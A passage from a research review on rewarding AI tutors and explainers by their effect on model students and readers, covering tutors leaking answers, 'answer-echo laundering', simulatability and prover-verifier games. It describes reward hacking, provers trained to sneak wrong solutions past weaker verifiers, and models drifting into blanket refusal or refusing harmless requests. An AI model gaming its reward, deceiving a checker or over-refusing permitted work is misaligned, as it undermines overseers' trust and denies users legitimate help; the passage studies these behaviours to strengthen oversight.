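The differences with 17,000 explanations are small. One of the three tests is a competition with only 30 problems, and one extra correct answer on it accounts for more than half of the larger student's lead. The advantage of five or six points with 1,000 explanations is more convincing, as is a separate check of the reward itself. Before the main training, the researchers had the teacher write 16 explanations for each question and ranked them by reward. They then trained 16 students, one on the top-ranked explanations, one on the second-ranked, and so on. The correlation between rank and final performance was above 0.89.

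These students took their final tests on new questions without seeing an explanation, which is the right kind of test. But during training, the reward was based on the same problem the teacher had explained, while the student could still see the explanation. Only the second term discouraged the teacher from simply telling the student the answer. The first term also measures how strongly an explanation moves the student toward whatever solution the teacher was given. The solutions here were correct, but if some had been wrong, this term would have trained the teacher to argue for them.

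### When the test repeats the lesson

A tutor that talks with its student has more ways to give the answer away. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trains such a tutor with a method later known as TutorRL. The tutor and a student model discuss a mathematics problem, and then the student tries the same problem several times while it can still see the conversation. The reward is the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty λ if any of several model judges finds that the tutor gave the solution away or was otherwise unhelpful.

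| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty, training tripled the rate at which the tutor gave solutions away. Some tutors with little or no penalty left the student only the last sum to do, with questions like "2+3=?".

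A penalty can outweigh the reward a tutor gains by telling the student the answer, but it has to be the right size. Suppose a student would solve a problem 30% of the time after hints and 95% of the time after being told the answer. Telling then adds 0.65 to the reward, so it still raises the total if the penalty λ is 0.5 but lowers it if λ is 0.75. On easier problems a smaller penalty would be enough, and a very large one can make the tutor withhold help. A larger penalty also doesn't always reduce telling. At λ = 1, the tutor gave away more solutions (18.4%) than at λ = 0.75.

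Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UCO*, agree that correct answers cannot distinguish students who understand from students who echo the tutor. They instead reward the tutor partly for how probable a correct reply is for the student after each message. This may not solve the problem, because a student that has just read the answer will also find it probable. Their other reward is probably the better safeguard. It estimates which of five levels of help, from an open question to a worked example, makes the student most likely to succeed, and rewards the tutor for giving one level less.

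### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) changed the test. Their method, EDUARDO, trains tutor models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to teach mathematics to a frozen student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The student's test is a variant of the problem from the lesson. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote thousands of these variants by changing the numbers or the story while keeping the method, then solved each one in a fresh session to check the answer. In one lesson, the problem is to find *m*² − 2*m* + 1, where *m* is a root of *x*² − 2*x* − 7 = 0. The student doesn't need to solve for *m*, because rearranging the equation gives *m*² − 2*m* = 7, so the answer is 8. The test problem is to find *r*² − 5*r* + 10, where *r* is a root of *x*² − 5*x* − 4 = 0. Remembering 8 doesn't help here, but the same method gives 14.

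Before the test, the software replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" and keeps the student's. If the tutor explained the trick and the student replied "Thanks, so it's 8", the remaining text contains nothing useful. But if the tutor asked what the equation implies about *m*² − 2*m*, and the student worked out that it equals 7, the student can still reuse that line. The student is a frozen model with no memory of the lesson beyond its text, so its own messages stand in for what a person would remember.

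Each conversation must also pass two checks by a separate judge model. First, the tutor must be factually correct and correct any mistakes the student makes. Second, it must not give away the solution. The judge fails a tutor that states the answer before the student does, lays out the whole path, or names the key method before the student has tried anything. This applies to hints phrased as questions too, so "what do you get when you factor out *x*?" counts as naming the method if factoring is the key step.

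If a conversation passes both gates and the student improves, the reward is

reward = (after − before) / (1 − before) × efficiency

The first part is the normalised gain, with both success rates estimated from 16 attempts at the new problem. Suppose the student solves it 25% of the time before the lesson and 55% afterwards. The gain is (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.40. If the efficiency factor is 0.9, the reward is 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the tutor had failed either gate, it would have received a fixed penalty of −0.2, however much the student improved. If the student does worse after a lesson that passes both gates, the reward is just the change in its success rate, which is negative.

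The efficiency factor discourages long messages. A message of *n* tokens counts in full up to 150 tokens, and beyond that by

1 / (1 + ((*n* − 150) / 150)²)

so a tutor whose messages all ran to 200 tokens would get exactly 0.9. A similar discount applies when the tutor's private reasoning exceeds 512 tokens per message. Unlike the length penalty that Clark and colleagues studied, this one charges nothing below the limit, so it gives no reason to shorten a sentence that is already in a short message.

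### When telling costs nothing

To find out what each part does, Macina and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter tutor with one part removed at a time. The last column shows how often an automatic scorer of teaching quality rated the tutor's message higher than the one a human teacher had written at the same point.

| Version | Student's gain on new problems | Conversations that handed over the solution | Preferred to human teacher's message |
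|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words visible in test | +0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over solutions about twice as often, and the student gained almost as much. The new problem and the hidden messages had removed the advantage of telling over asking but had not made telling worse, so training did not discourage a tutor that already tended to tell. The 13% in the third row is misleadingly low, because over a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student empty after its reasoning ran past the limit, and so couldn't give anything away.

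The student's gain reveals little about the tutor, as the results of other tutors on the same test show. An untrained Qwen3-14B gave away the solution in 98% of conversations and produced a gain of 0.19, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it away in 5% and produced 0.21. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model still produced a gain of 0.10, although 70% of its messages were empty. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the student's own attempts during the lesson. A trial with people would measure this practice effect by including a group that received no help. Macina and colleagues themselves call the simulated gain a weak instrument for ranking tutors.

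The best evidence that the new problem and the hidden messages improve teaching is the last column of the table, which comes from a model that scores text. No student, human or artificial, demonstrably learned more because of them. The researchers also trained each version only once, at one size. Reinforcement learning can give different results with another random seed, so the 13-point gaps in the last column may be partly luck. The jump from 31% to 61% is harder to explain as luck, especially since the gates directly penalize giving away solutions.

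After training, the 27-billion-parameter tutor explained less and asked for more justification. On a separate benchmark built on real tutoring sessions, explaining fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of its moves, and asking the student to justify something rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. Macina and colleagues present this as a technique the model discovered, since the reward does not include it. That is only partly convincing, because the tutor's training instructions included the claim that students remember best what they "put into their own words". The tutor also stopped assigning independent work. Assigning such work is a form of fading, which benefits students over several problems, but each training episode covered only one.

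*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discourages the teacher from giving away the answer by blocking messages rather than penalizing them. One checker blocks any message that reveals the final answer. Most of the student models also have a hidden preference, such as for a step-by-step plan or a comparison of two approaches, and a second checker blocks messages that don't suit it. When a message is blocked, the teacher receives a stock complaint and has to try something else. The student then attempts the same problem, seeing only the accepted messages. Across seven types of student, average accuracy was 69.0% with the trained teacher and 48.6% with the untrained one.

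When Xu and colleagues added a penalty of 0.25 for failing either check, the teacher's score on a separate benchmark of teaching responses fell from 79.2% to 70.6%. A penalty of 0.5 lowered it to 66.0%. They conclude that penalties based on fixed criteria make the teaching generalise less well. Unlike EDUARDO, whose tutor needed a penalty to stop it from telling, *Sherpa* already discourages telling, because an answer that never reaches the student can't raise the student's score and uses up one of a limited number of turns. The added penalty also punished wrong guesses about the student's preference, which the teacher can find out only by guessing.

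### When the reader needs the answer

Code reviewers need a verdict, but EDUARDO's second gate would fail a model that started by saying a function is unsafe because it compares the path before resolving its real location. Developers who train models for oversight would have to drop that gate. The ablation suggests that their models would then give answers freely, which is not a problem for a reviewer. The other two changes still suit oversight training because they restrict only what the student sees during the test.

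An explainer could give its verdict and reasons for one function, and the student could then write its own short notes. The software would then hide everything the explainer wrote and have the student judge several other functions, some safe and some unsafe. Suppose the student starts at 60% correct. A sound explanation that raises this to 72% earns 0.30 under EDUARDO's formula. A fluent but false explanation, which claims that comparing first is good enough, might lower it to 45% and earn −0.15. A judge who approves explanations that sound right could give both the same score.

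For this to work, developers need correct answers for the test functions. The explainer also has to be wrong sometimes during training, or it will never lose reward for defending a mistake. EDUARDO gives little evidence on this point because its first gate penalizes all lessons with factual errors equally, whatever the student learned from them. The experiment by Saha and colleagues is more encouraging because misleading explanations did their student so much harm. True and false explanations should differ in their effects far more than asking and telling did, but none of these studies measured this difference with the explanation hidden.

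The student's notes are a weak point. While developing EDUARDO, Macina and colleagues found tutors stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, so that it would remain in the student's own messages. Their correctness gate now rejects this, which they call "answer-echo laundering". An explainer that is allowed to state answers would have even more opportunity to dictate notes that list them. Limiting the length of the notes would help, and so would test cases varied enough that a memorised pattern would not solve them.

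The episodes could also be longer. If one student worked through ten functions before the test, an explainer might earn more reward by gradually leaving steps out. EDUARDO's single-problem lessons trained this behavior away. Longer episodes would slow training and make the reward noisier, because it would be harder to tell which of the ten explanations had helped.

### Model students and human readers

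All of these methods assume that explanations that help a weak model also help a person. The LessWrong commenter who advised against practising on weak models doubted this. Researchers have since tested how differently model students behave.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, looked at how model students respond to correction. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will get 63 for 82 − 25. Reminding the child about borrowing should help. Advice about some other mistake should not, and merely hearing that the answer is wrong should help less. The researchers told models to play a student who had given a wrong answer, then gave them one of these three kinds of feedback. They scored each model by

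selectivity = *T* − ½(*M* + *G*)

where *T*, *M* and *G* are how often the student switches to the right answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A student that responds only to targeted feedback would score close to 1 if that feedback always worked. The table shows some of the results for arithmetic problems.

| Model playing the student | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Selectivity |
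|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models mostly treated any criticism as a signal to solve the problem again, using knowledge that the imaginary student was supposed to lack. An explainer trained with such simulated students would get nearly as much reward for irrelevant advice as for a correct diagnosis. The test was somewhat harsh, because the researchers showed each model the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. They also had no figures for real students, some of whom would surely correct a careless mistake if told their answer was wrong. Even allowing for both, a difference of one or two points between good and irrelevant advice is very small.

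Macina and colleagues have a partial answer. Their student is also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but instead of playing a role, it makes its own mistakes on problems that it solves only about 28% of the time on average. Xu and colleagues likewise chose a student too weak to solve most of its problems alone, and Cetin and colleagues never asked theirs to pretend. This avoids fake confusion, but it doesn't make the students' real confusion like a human's. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes earlier research in which prompts lowered a model's scores without reliably producing the errors that learners make. A model that is weak without such prompts may differ from learners too, since it has read far more than any schoolchild and still fails at steps that many schoolchildren would find easy.

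Model students also behave unlike people during the lesson. According to *StudentSim* (2026), instructors find them too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. They read every word, don't get bored and don't mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding the way people do. This could explain why telling did EDUARDO's student no harm, while the Turkish students with a plain chatbot did worse on their exam than those without one. If so, model students will be least useful for detecting problems caused by human inattention and overconfidence. They should be better at detecting missing information, because neither a model nor a person can apply a step the explanation left out.

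More realistic simulated students may help. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that prompted models imitated real students poorly in mathematics tutoring. Models trained on tutoring data did much better but were still limited. Do and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on invented examples of students who held on to their misconceptions, which raised its selectivity on arithmetic problems by 0.56. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by only 0.09 on real multiple-choice questions with more finely divided misconceptions. *StudentSim* trains simulators on data from real learners, to use as a source of reward for tutors. It leaves open how closely a simulator's response to guidance matches that of the same person.

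Using related models in several roles creates another risk. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) calls this circularity and warns that the same simulated conversations can shape both a tutor and the benchmark that measures it. Cetin and colleagues built their teacher and its student from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so part of what the teacher learned may be how to explain things to itself. But its explanations also helped a student more than four times as large. EDUARDO's student comes from a different model family than its tutors, but the judge behind the gates comes from the same family as the tutors.

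None of the experiments with Sakana's teachers, TutorRL, EDUARDO or *Sherpa* measured learning in people. The closest is a survey in which 96 high school teachers compared short responses from *Sherpa*'s teacher with those of the untrained model. When they had a preference, they chose the trained model's response 79.6% of the time. But the survey measured opinions about text, and in the trial by Northcutt and colleagues such opinions poorly predicted which tutors taught well.

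People could not replace model students during training. A typical EDUARDO run has about 25,600 conversations, which would take more than 4,000 hours at ten minutes each. Using people to test the result is much more practical. Northcutt and colleagues measured human learning with 13 AI tutors in each section of their exam, so a trial of a few versions of one explainer is feasible. The most useful design would repeat the ranking experiment of Cetin and colleagues with human readers. Researchers would give people explanations that had earned high, middling or low rewards from a model student, then test them on new cases without the explanations. If people learned no more from the high-reward explanations, developers would know that the student model was a poor substitute for people before they had trained with it for long.

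## Explanations that let readers predict the model

A student's test score measures how well an explanation taught the subject. Sometimes an overseer also needs to know how the model itself behaves, including where it goes wrong. Researchers measure whether an explanation conveys this by asking readers to predict the model's answers to new questions, and some have used the accuracy of these predictions as a training reward.

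### Understanding the subject and understanding the system

Suppose Asha and Ben both work with the model that called the invoice function safe. Asha understands the subject well enough to judge other functions herself, because she has learned why a program must work out the real location before it compares paths. Ben hasn't learned this, but he understands the model, because he has noticed that it approves almost anything containing the comment "input sanitised".

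An overseer who checks every piece of work can usually manage with Asha's knowledge. Ben's knowledge becomes important when people make decisions about work that nobody will check, such as whether the model may approve minor changes overnight. Safety testers also need it, because they want to know before release which dangerous requests a model will refuse.

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing whether a model's explanation of one answer lets people infer how it will answer related questions, called *counterfactuals*. An explanation that does this well has high *counterfactual simulatability*.

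*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A model answers that dolphins swim and explains that "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would infer that the model will also answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

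Chen and colleagues score explanations in two ways. The reader infers the model's answer to each new question, or marks the question as one that the explanation doesn't settle. After dropping the unsettled questions,

precision = share of questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

Suppose the new questions are whether salmon, sea turtles, starfish, sponges and eagles swim. The reader can't infer an answer about eagles from the explanation, but infers "yes" for the other four. If the model answers yes for salmon and sea turtles but no for starfish and sponges, precision is 2/4, or 50%. If the four questions have an average similarity of 0.4, generality is 0.6. A narrower explanation, such as "dolphins push themselves along with their tails, as whales do", might have 100% precision. But the reader could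 use it to infer answers only about similar animals, so its generality might be 0.2.

Precision doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are correct. If the model said yes to all four animals, the first explanation's precision would rise to 100%, even though the model would be wrong about starfish, which mostly crawl, and about sponges.

When Chen and colleagues had people make these inferences for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision on yes-or-no questions was between 77% and 84%. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, then denied that pork belly was hard to find. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01, compared with 0.39 between different people's ratings). Training for approval would therefore be unlikely to improve precision.

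### Why readers predict twice

An explanation may contribute little to a precision of 80%. Anyone who assumes that the model knows basic facts can predict its answer about salmon without help. The *two-phase protocol* measures how much readers could already predict. In the first phase, a reader sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, and predicts the model's answer to the new one. In the second, the reader also sees the explanation and predicts again, and the explanation gets credit only for the improvement.

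Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, scale that improvement in the same way as the normalised gain in education research:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is negative when an explanation misleads. If it lowers readers' accuracy from 80% to 76%, for example, the gain is −0.2.

Seeing the question a second time may itself improve readers' predictions, so a careful experiment would include a group that predicts twice without seeing the explanation.

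### From no gain to some gain

Early results were discouraging. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) wrote yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. They avoided questions with objective answers, because a calculus lesson would help a reader predict the answers of any model that is good at calculus without revealing anything about that model. They also put new details in the test questions so that a reader could not succeed just by finding a similar example.

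GPT-4 acted as the reader, and for each test question it saw ten similar questions with the model's answers, either with or without explanations. The researchers tried four kinds of explanation, including the model's own step-by-step reasoning and the words its attention mechanism weighted most heavily. Averaged across topics, none of them improved GPT-4's predictions. But the models it had to predict were small even for 2023, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about current models.

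In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues reported better results for 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most questions described a person, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and the follow-up changed one or two details. Five other models predicted the answers to the follow-ups, and explanations improved their predictions for all 18 models, with normalised gains from 0.11 to 0.37.

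However, all five predictors were wrong for between 5% and 15% of explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that language models can answer the same question differently each time, so one run may be a poor test of an explanation. To check this, Mayne and colleagues calculated how well a predictor would do on two models if it always knew each model's most likely answer. Its normalised gain would be 0.78 for one model and 0.91 for the other, compared with about 0.35 for the real predictors. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the shortfall, but not most of it.

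Much of the gain in prediction accuracy may come from learning about the task rather than the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, but the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) found something similar using questions about short passages. A Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 percentage points and of other models' answers by 18.

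Hong and Roth also found that step-by-step reasoning written before the answer helped far more than explanations written afterwards. Quoting the sentence that most influenced the answer helped by 10 to 17 points, but when another model rewrote that evidence as fluent prose, the benefit fell to about 2 points. The figures for step-by-step reasoning may overstate its benefit. In the paper's example of a success, the reasoning already mentions the "Office of Eastern Medicine", the subject of the follow-up question. Reasoning that didn't happen to cover the next question would help a reader less.

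Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) is the only one of these 2026 studies with human readers, and its result is the least encouraging. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

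| Study | Who predicted | Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 28 people | Both kinds | 2 |
| January 2026 | Weaker model | Both kinds | About 31 |
| January 2026 | Stronger model | Both kinds | About 15 |
| February 2026 | Five models | Model's own | 4 to 11 |
| June 2026 | One model | Written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| June 2026 | One model | Step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |

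Hong and Roth are generous in concluding from the January study that explanations help people anticipate a model. The rise in confidence looks more like the illusion of explanatory depth than better understanding, and some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. The study was small. It also used an old model, and explanations from newer models may help people more.

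### Predicting summaries and medical advice

Readers may be able to predict some of what a summary will include, but not its exact wording. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore break an explanation into separate points. If a model explains that a summary should mention the key event and quote a witness, the reader expects it to do both whenever an article contains both. Precision is the share of expected points that appear in the summaries.

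In a small test with GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The medical figures are uncertain because the software that split the explanations into points made mistakes in 13 of 30 cases. The news figures may be too high because the researchers asked for general explanations, and most people would expect a summary to mention the key event anyway. The test had no first phase of predictions made without the explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations added.

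### Training an explainer to make a model predictable

Researchers have tried to train for simulatability since at least 2020. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), a model learned to write explanations that helped a second model predict the first model's answers, with a penalty for explanations that gave the answer away.

Malladi and Srivastava presented OPeX, a method for training one model to explain another, in *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. OPeX uses two scores as rewards. Recoverability measures how well an explanation reproduces the other model's outputs on examples already seen, and simulatability measures how well it predicts outputs on new inputs.

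For example, an invented model approves or rejects loan applications. The explainer writes several candidate explanations of ten of its decisions, including "It approves people who earn over £30,000 and have never missed a payment". Applying this rule to those ten applications gives the model's decision in all ten cases, so recoverability is 1. Applying it to 20 new applications gives the right prediction for 17, so simulatability is 0.85.

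If recoverability were the only reward, the explainer could list the ten decisions. Rewarding simulatability as well prevents this, because a list doesn't help predict the decision on an eleventh application. OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, so its explanations fit the examples better than they fit new cases. Although OPeX has only 8 billion parameters, its explanations outperformed those written by GPT-4o and by people.

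Malladi and Srivastava also tested OPeX with human users, who predicted the model's behavior 15% more accurately than with strong alternatives. This is some of the best evidence that a reward for prediction can produce explanations that help people. But OPeX learns about a model only from its inputs and outputs, so it can't reveal a behavior that never appears in the examples.

### Matching a model's description of itself to its behaviour

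*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe itself. In the main experiment, the researchers ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. Separately, they give it a request of that type, such as one for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. The model doesn't see either answer when writing the other. Before training, it wrote that it would refuse such requests, but it also wrote the argument.

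Training can remove this mismatch from either side. In *explanation training*, the researchers sample several descriptions and reward those that fit the model's most likely response, so it learns to admit that it sometimes complies. In *behaviour training*, they sample several responses and reward those that fit its most likely description, so it learns to refuse. The two can also run together:

total loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

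where λ is 0 for explanation training alone and 1 for behaviour training alone.

Deciding whether a response fits a description takes judgement, so the researchers used a jury of language models told to reason from conflicting ethical theories. The models would disagree when applying a vague rule such as "be respectful", but should reach similar verdicts with a precise one.

Pres and colleagues tested whether the descriptions had become more useful by having Gemini 2.5 Flash predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Explanation training raised the normalised simulatability gain from −0.09 to 0.81. Gemini also wrote requests that the model, by its own description, should refuse. The model refused 36% of them before explanation training and 92% afterwards.

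Behaviour training made the model safer but no easier to predict. Harmful requests designed to get past its safeguards succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 15%, but the normalised gain fell to −0.29. The model followed its own rules more closely, but the rules were still too vague to help an outsider predict what it would do. It also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Training both together gave a normalised gain of 0.66 and cut the attack success rate to 3.5%.

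A simpler experiment avoids the need for a jury. The researchers taught a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, they never told the model the probability. It learned to produce roughly the right mix of heads and tails for these coins but couldn't state the probabilities. Self-CTRL then rewarded it for stating probabilities that matched its own flips. If the model produced seven heads and three tails, a stated probability *p* would score

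7 log *p* + 3 log(1 − *p*)

which is about −6.1 for *p* = 0.7 and −6.9 for *p* = 0.5. On ten coins that the researchers had kept out of this training, agreement between stated and actual frequencies rose from an *R*² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. A model that had been told the right probabilities for all the other coins reached 0.62. The model therefore learned to report on its behaviour more generally, instead of memorising an answer for each coin.

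### Training on the model's internal computations

A description can predict behaviour well without matching what happens inside the model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) trains models to answer questions about their own internals in words. The researchers use existing analysis tools to work out the correct answers for training.

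| Question | How the researchers find the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What does this internal pattern represent? | Look for text that activates it | City names |
| What would change if this part of the computation were different? | Swap in activity recorded on another input | Use activity from "Rome is the capital of" while the model reads "Paris is the capital of" |
| Which words in the input mattered? | Remove some and run the model again | Take out "Hint: B" |

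The last question would be the most useful to a code reviewer. If a model correctly reports that it would have called the invoice function unsafe without the comment "input sanitised", the reviewer learns that the model's verdict depended on the comment, which took Ben months to notice.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models have *privileged access* to their own workings, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can learn to explain it. They trained several models to describe internal patterns in Llama-3.1-8B. Another model then scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 against reference labels.

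| Model trained to explain Llama-3.1-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after learning to align its internal patterns | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without that step | 63.9 |
| Label of the most similar pattern in the training data | 58.5 |

The model did better than a much larger one, but no better than its close relatives. This suggests that the advantage comes from similar internals rather than from being the same model. Part of the larger model's disadvantage came from difficulty reading patterns from a differently built network, since it gained ten points after learning to align them with its own. The researchers also found an advantage for self-explanation on the question about removing words. That question is ordinary text, so difficulty reading another network's patterns can't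 explain that advantage.

Together with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations, this is reasonable evidence that models have privileged access. But they may not use it when someone simply asks for an explanation. Li and colleagues report that models often need training before they can explain their internals at all.

### When a model becomes predictable in the wrong way

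A model can become easy to predict by becoming worse. Pres and colleagues point out that the rule "refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" would be very easy to apply but would make a poor safety policy. Similarly, a model whose stated rule is to refuse everything is perfectly consistent if it does so. To prevent this, the researchers had to add a reward for engaging with requests. They also found that models tended to settle on the principle "be safe" for every situation, which doesn't help anyone predict a model's response because almost any response fits it.

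Explanation training avoids most of this danger because it aims to leave behaviour unchanged. Pres and colleagues warn that behaviour training, which does change behaviour, may discourage strategies that work but are hard to put into words. AlphaZero's quiet queen retreat, which grandmasters had to learn from examples, might be one such strategy. Developers who reward predictability should therefore also measure how well the model does its job.

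A different problem is that model readers, which most of these experiments rely on, can predict some of a model's mistakes without an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that assigns biographies to professions. The classifiers were right on half of the test cases, so a reader that always chose the correct category would score 50%. Given only the names of the categories, model readers scored above 70% on several datasets, which required matching at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions little.

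Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class 1" didn't solve this. The best-scoring explanations revealed which label stood for "surgeon" but contained no information about how the classifier decided. Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation of this kind as a comparison, and testing mainly on cases that the model gets wrong.

The evidence on whether model readers resemble people varies with the task people are given. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as well as they agreed with each other. But those readers had passed a qualifying test and followed strict instructions to infer only what the explanation implied. The volunteers in the January study guessed what the model would say, and a model judge matched their guesses only about 60% of the time, against around 50% by chance. A reward from model readers may therefore favour explanations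 that are logically sufficient but that people don't use well.

Even a reader who predicts a model perfectly may not know when it is wrong. Someone who reads the model's explanation that all aquatic animals swim can correctly predict that it will say starfish swim, and may believe it. Ben can predict that the model will approve a function because of its comment, but unless he knows that a comment doesn't protect anything, he has no reason to object. Both explanations would receive the full reward if it were based only on prediction.

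A better test would have readers predict the model's verdict on each new function and also give the right answer. The most informative cases are those where the model is wrong and the reader predicts its verdict but rejects it. Some readers will do well only on prediction, but they can still be useful if they work with someone who knows the subject. For example, once Ben reports that the model relies on comments, Asha can look for functions where that would be dangerous.

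## Training for solutions that a weaker checker can verify

A reader who predicts a model's answers perfectly may still accept the wrong ones. Researchers have therefore tried training models to write solutions in which a weaker checker can find the mistakes. They use a game that rewards a model both for correct solutions that the checker accepts and for wrong ones that it fails to catch.

### Completeness and soundness

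The prover-verifier game comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier needs a procedure that works even when the prover lies. Anil and colleagues turned this into a training method in 2021 and tried it on yes-or-no problems. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems.

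Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* gives the right answer to problem *x*, and 0 if not. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it. A helpful prover *h* is checkable if two conditions hold:

completeness: for every *x*, *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1

soundness: for every *x* and every prover *s*, if *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0 then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0

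Completeness means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, whichever prover wrote it. Soundness amounts to a recovery rate of 100% against a prover that is trying to lower that rate. Each condition is easy to meet without the other. For example, a verifier that rejects everything is sound but not complete.

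Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against provers of the same kind as the helpful one, because an overseer needs protection from the models actually in use. Real models and people can't meet even this requirement, so the experiments are designed to approximate it.

### The game, round by round

The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The researchers knew the right answer to every problem. Each round had three steps:

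1. They trained the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using a pool with equal numbers of both.
2. They trained the prover against that verifier. A prompt told the prover, at random, to be *helpful* or *sneaky*. The helpful role earned reward for right solutions with high scores, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions with high scores.
3. They added the prover's new solutions to the pool and began the next round with fresh copies of both models.

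OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in that solution is right, but the mistake is in reading the problem.

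To compute the reward, the researchers subtracted the average score for each problem from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average received −1, even if its answer was right. A solution that scored 0.5 above the average received 0.5 if its answer suited the prover's role and −0.5 if it didn't. A helpful prover could therefore be penalized less for a convincing solution with a wrong answer than for an unconvincing solution with the right one.

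Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, but this worked worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to tell them apart by style without checking the mathematics.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and one solution gave the total for the Shawna problem as 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover of equal ability can predict its mistakes. The researchers did not tune the settings for each verifier size, so these limits may not be fundamental.

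### People as checkers

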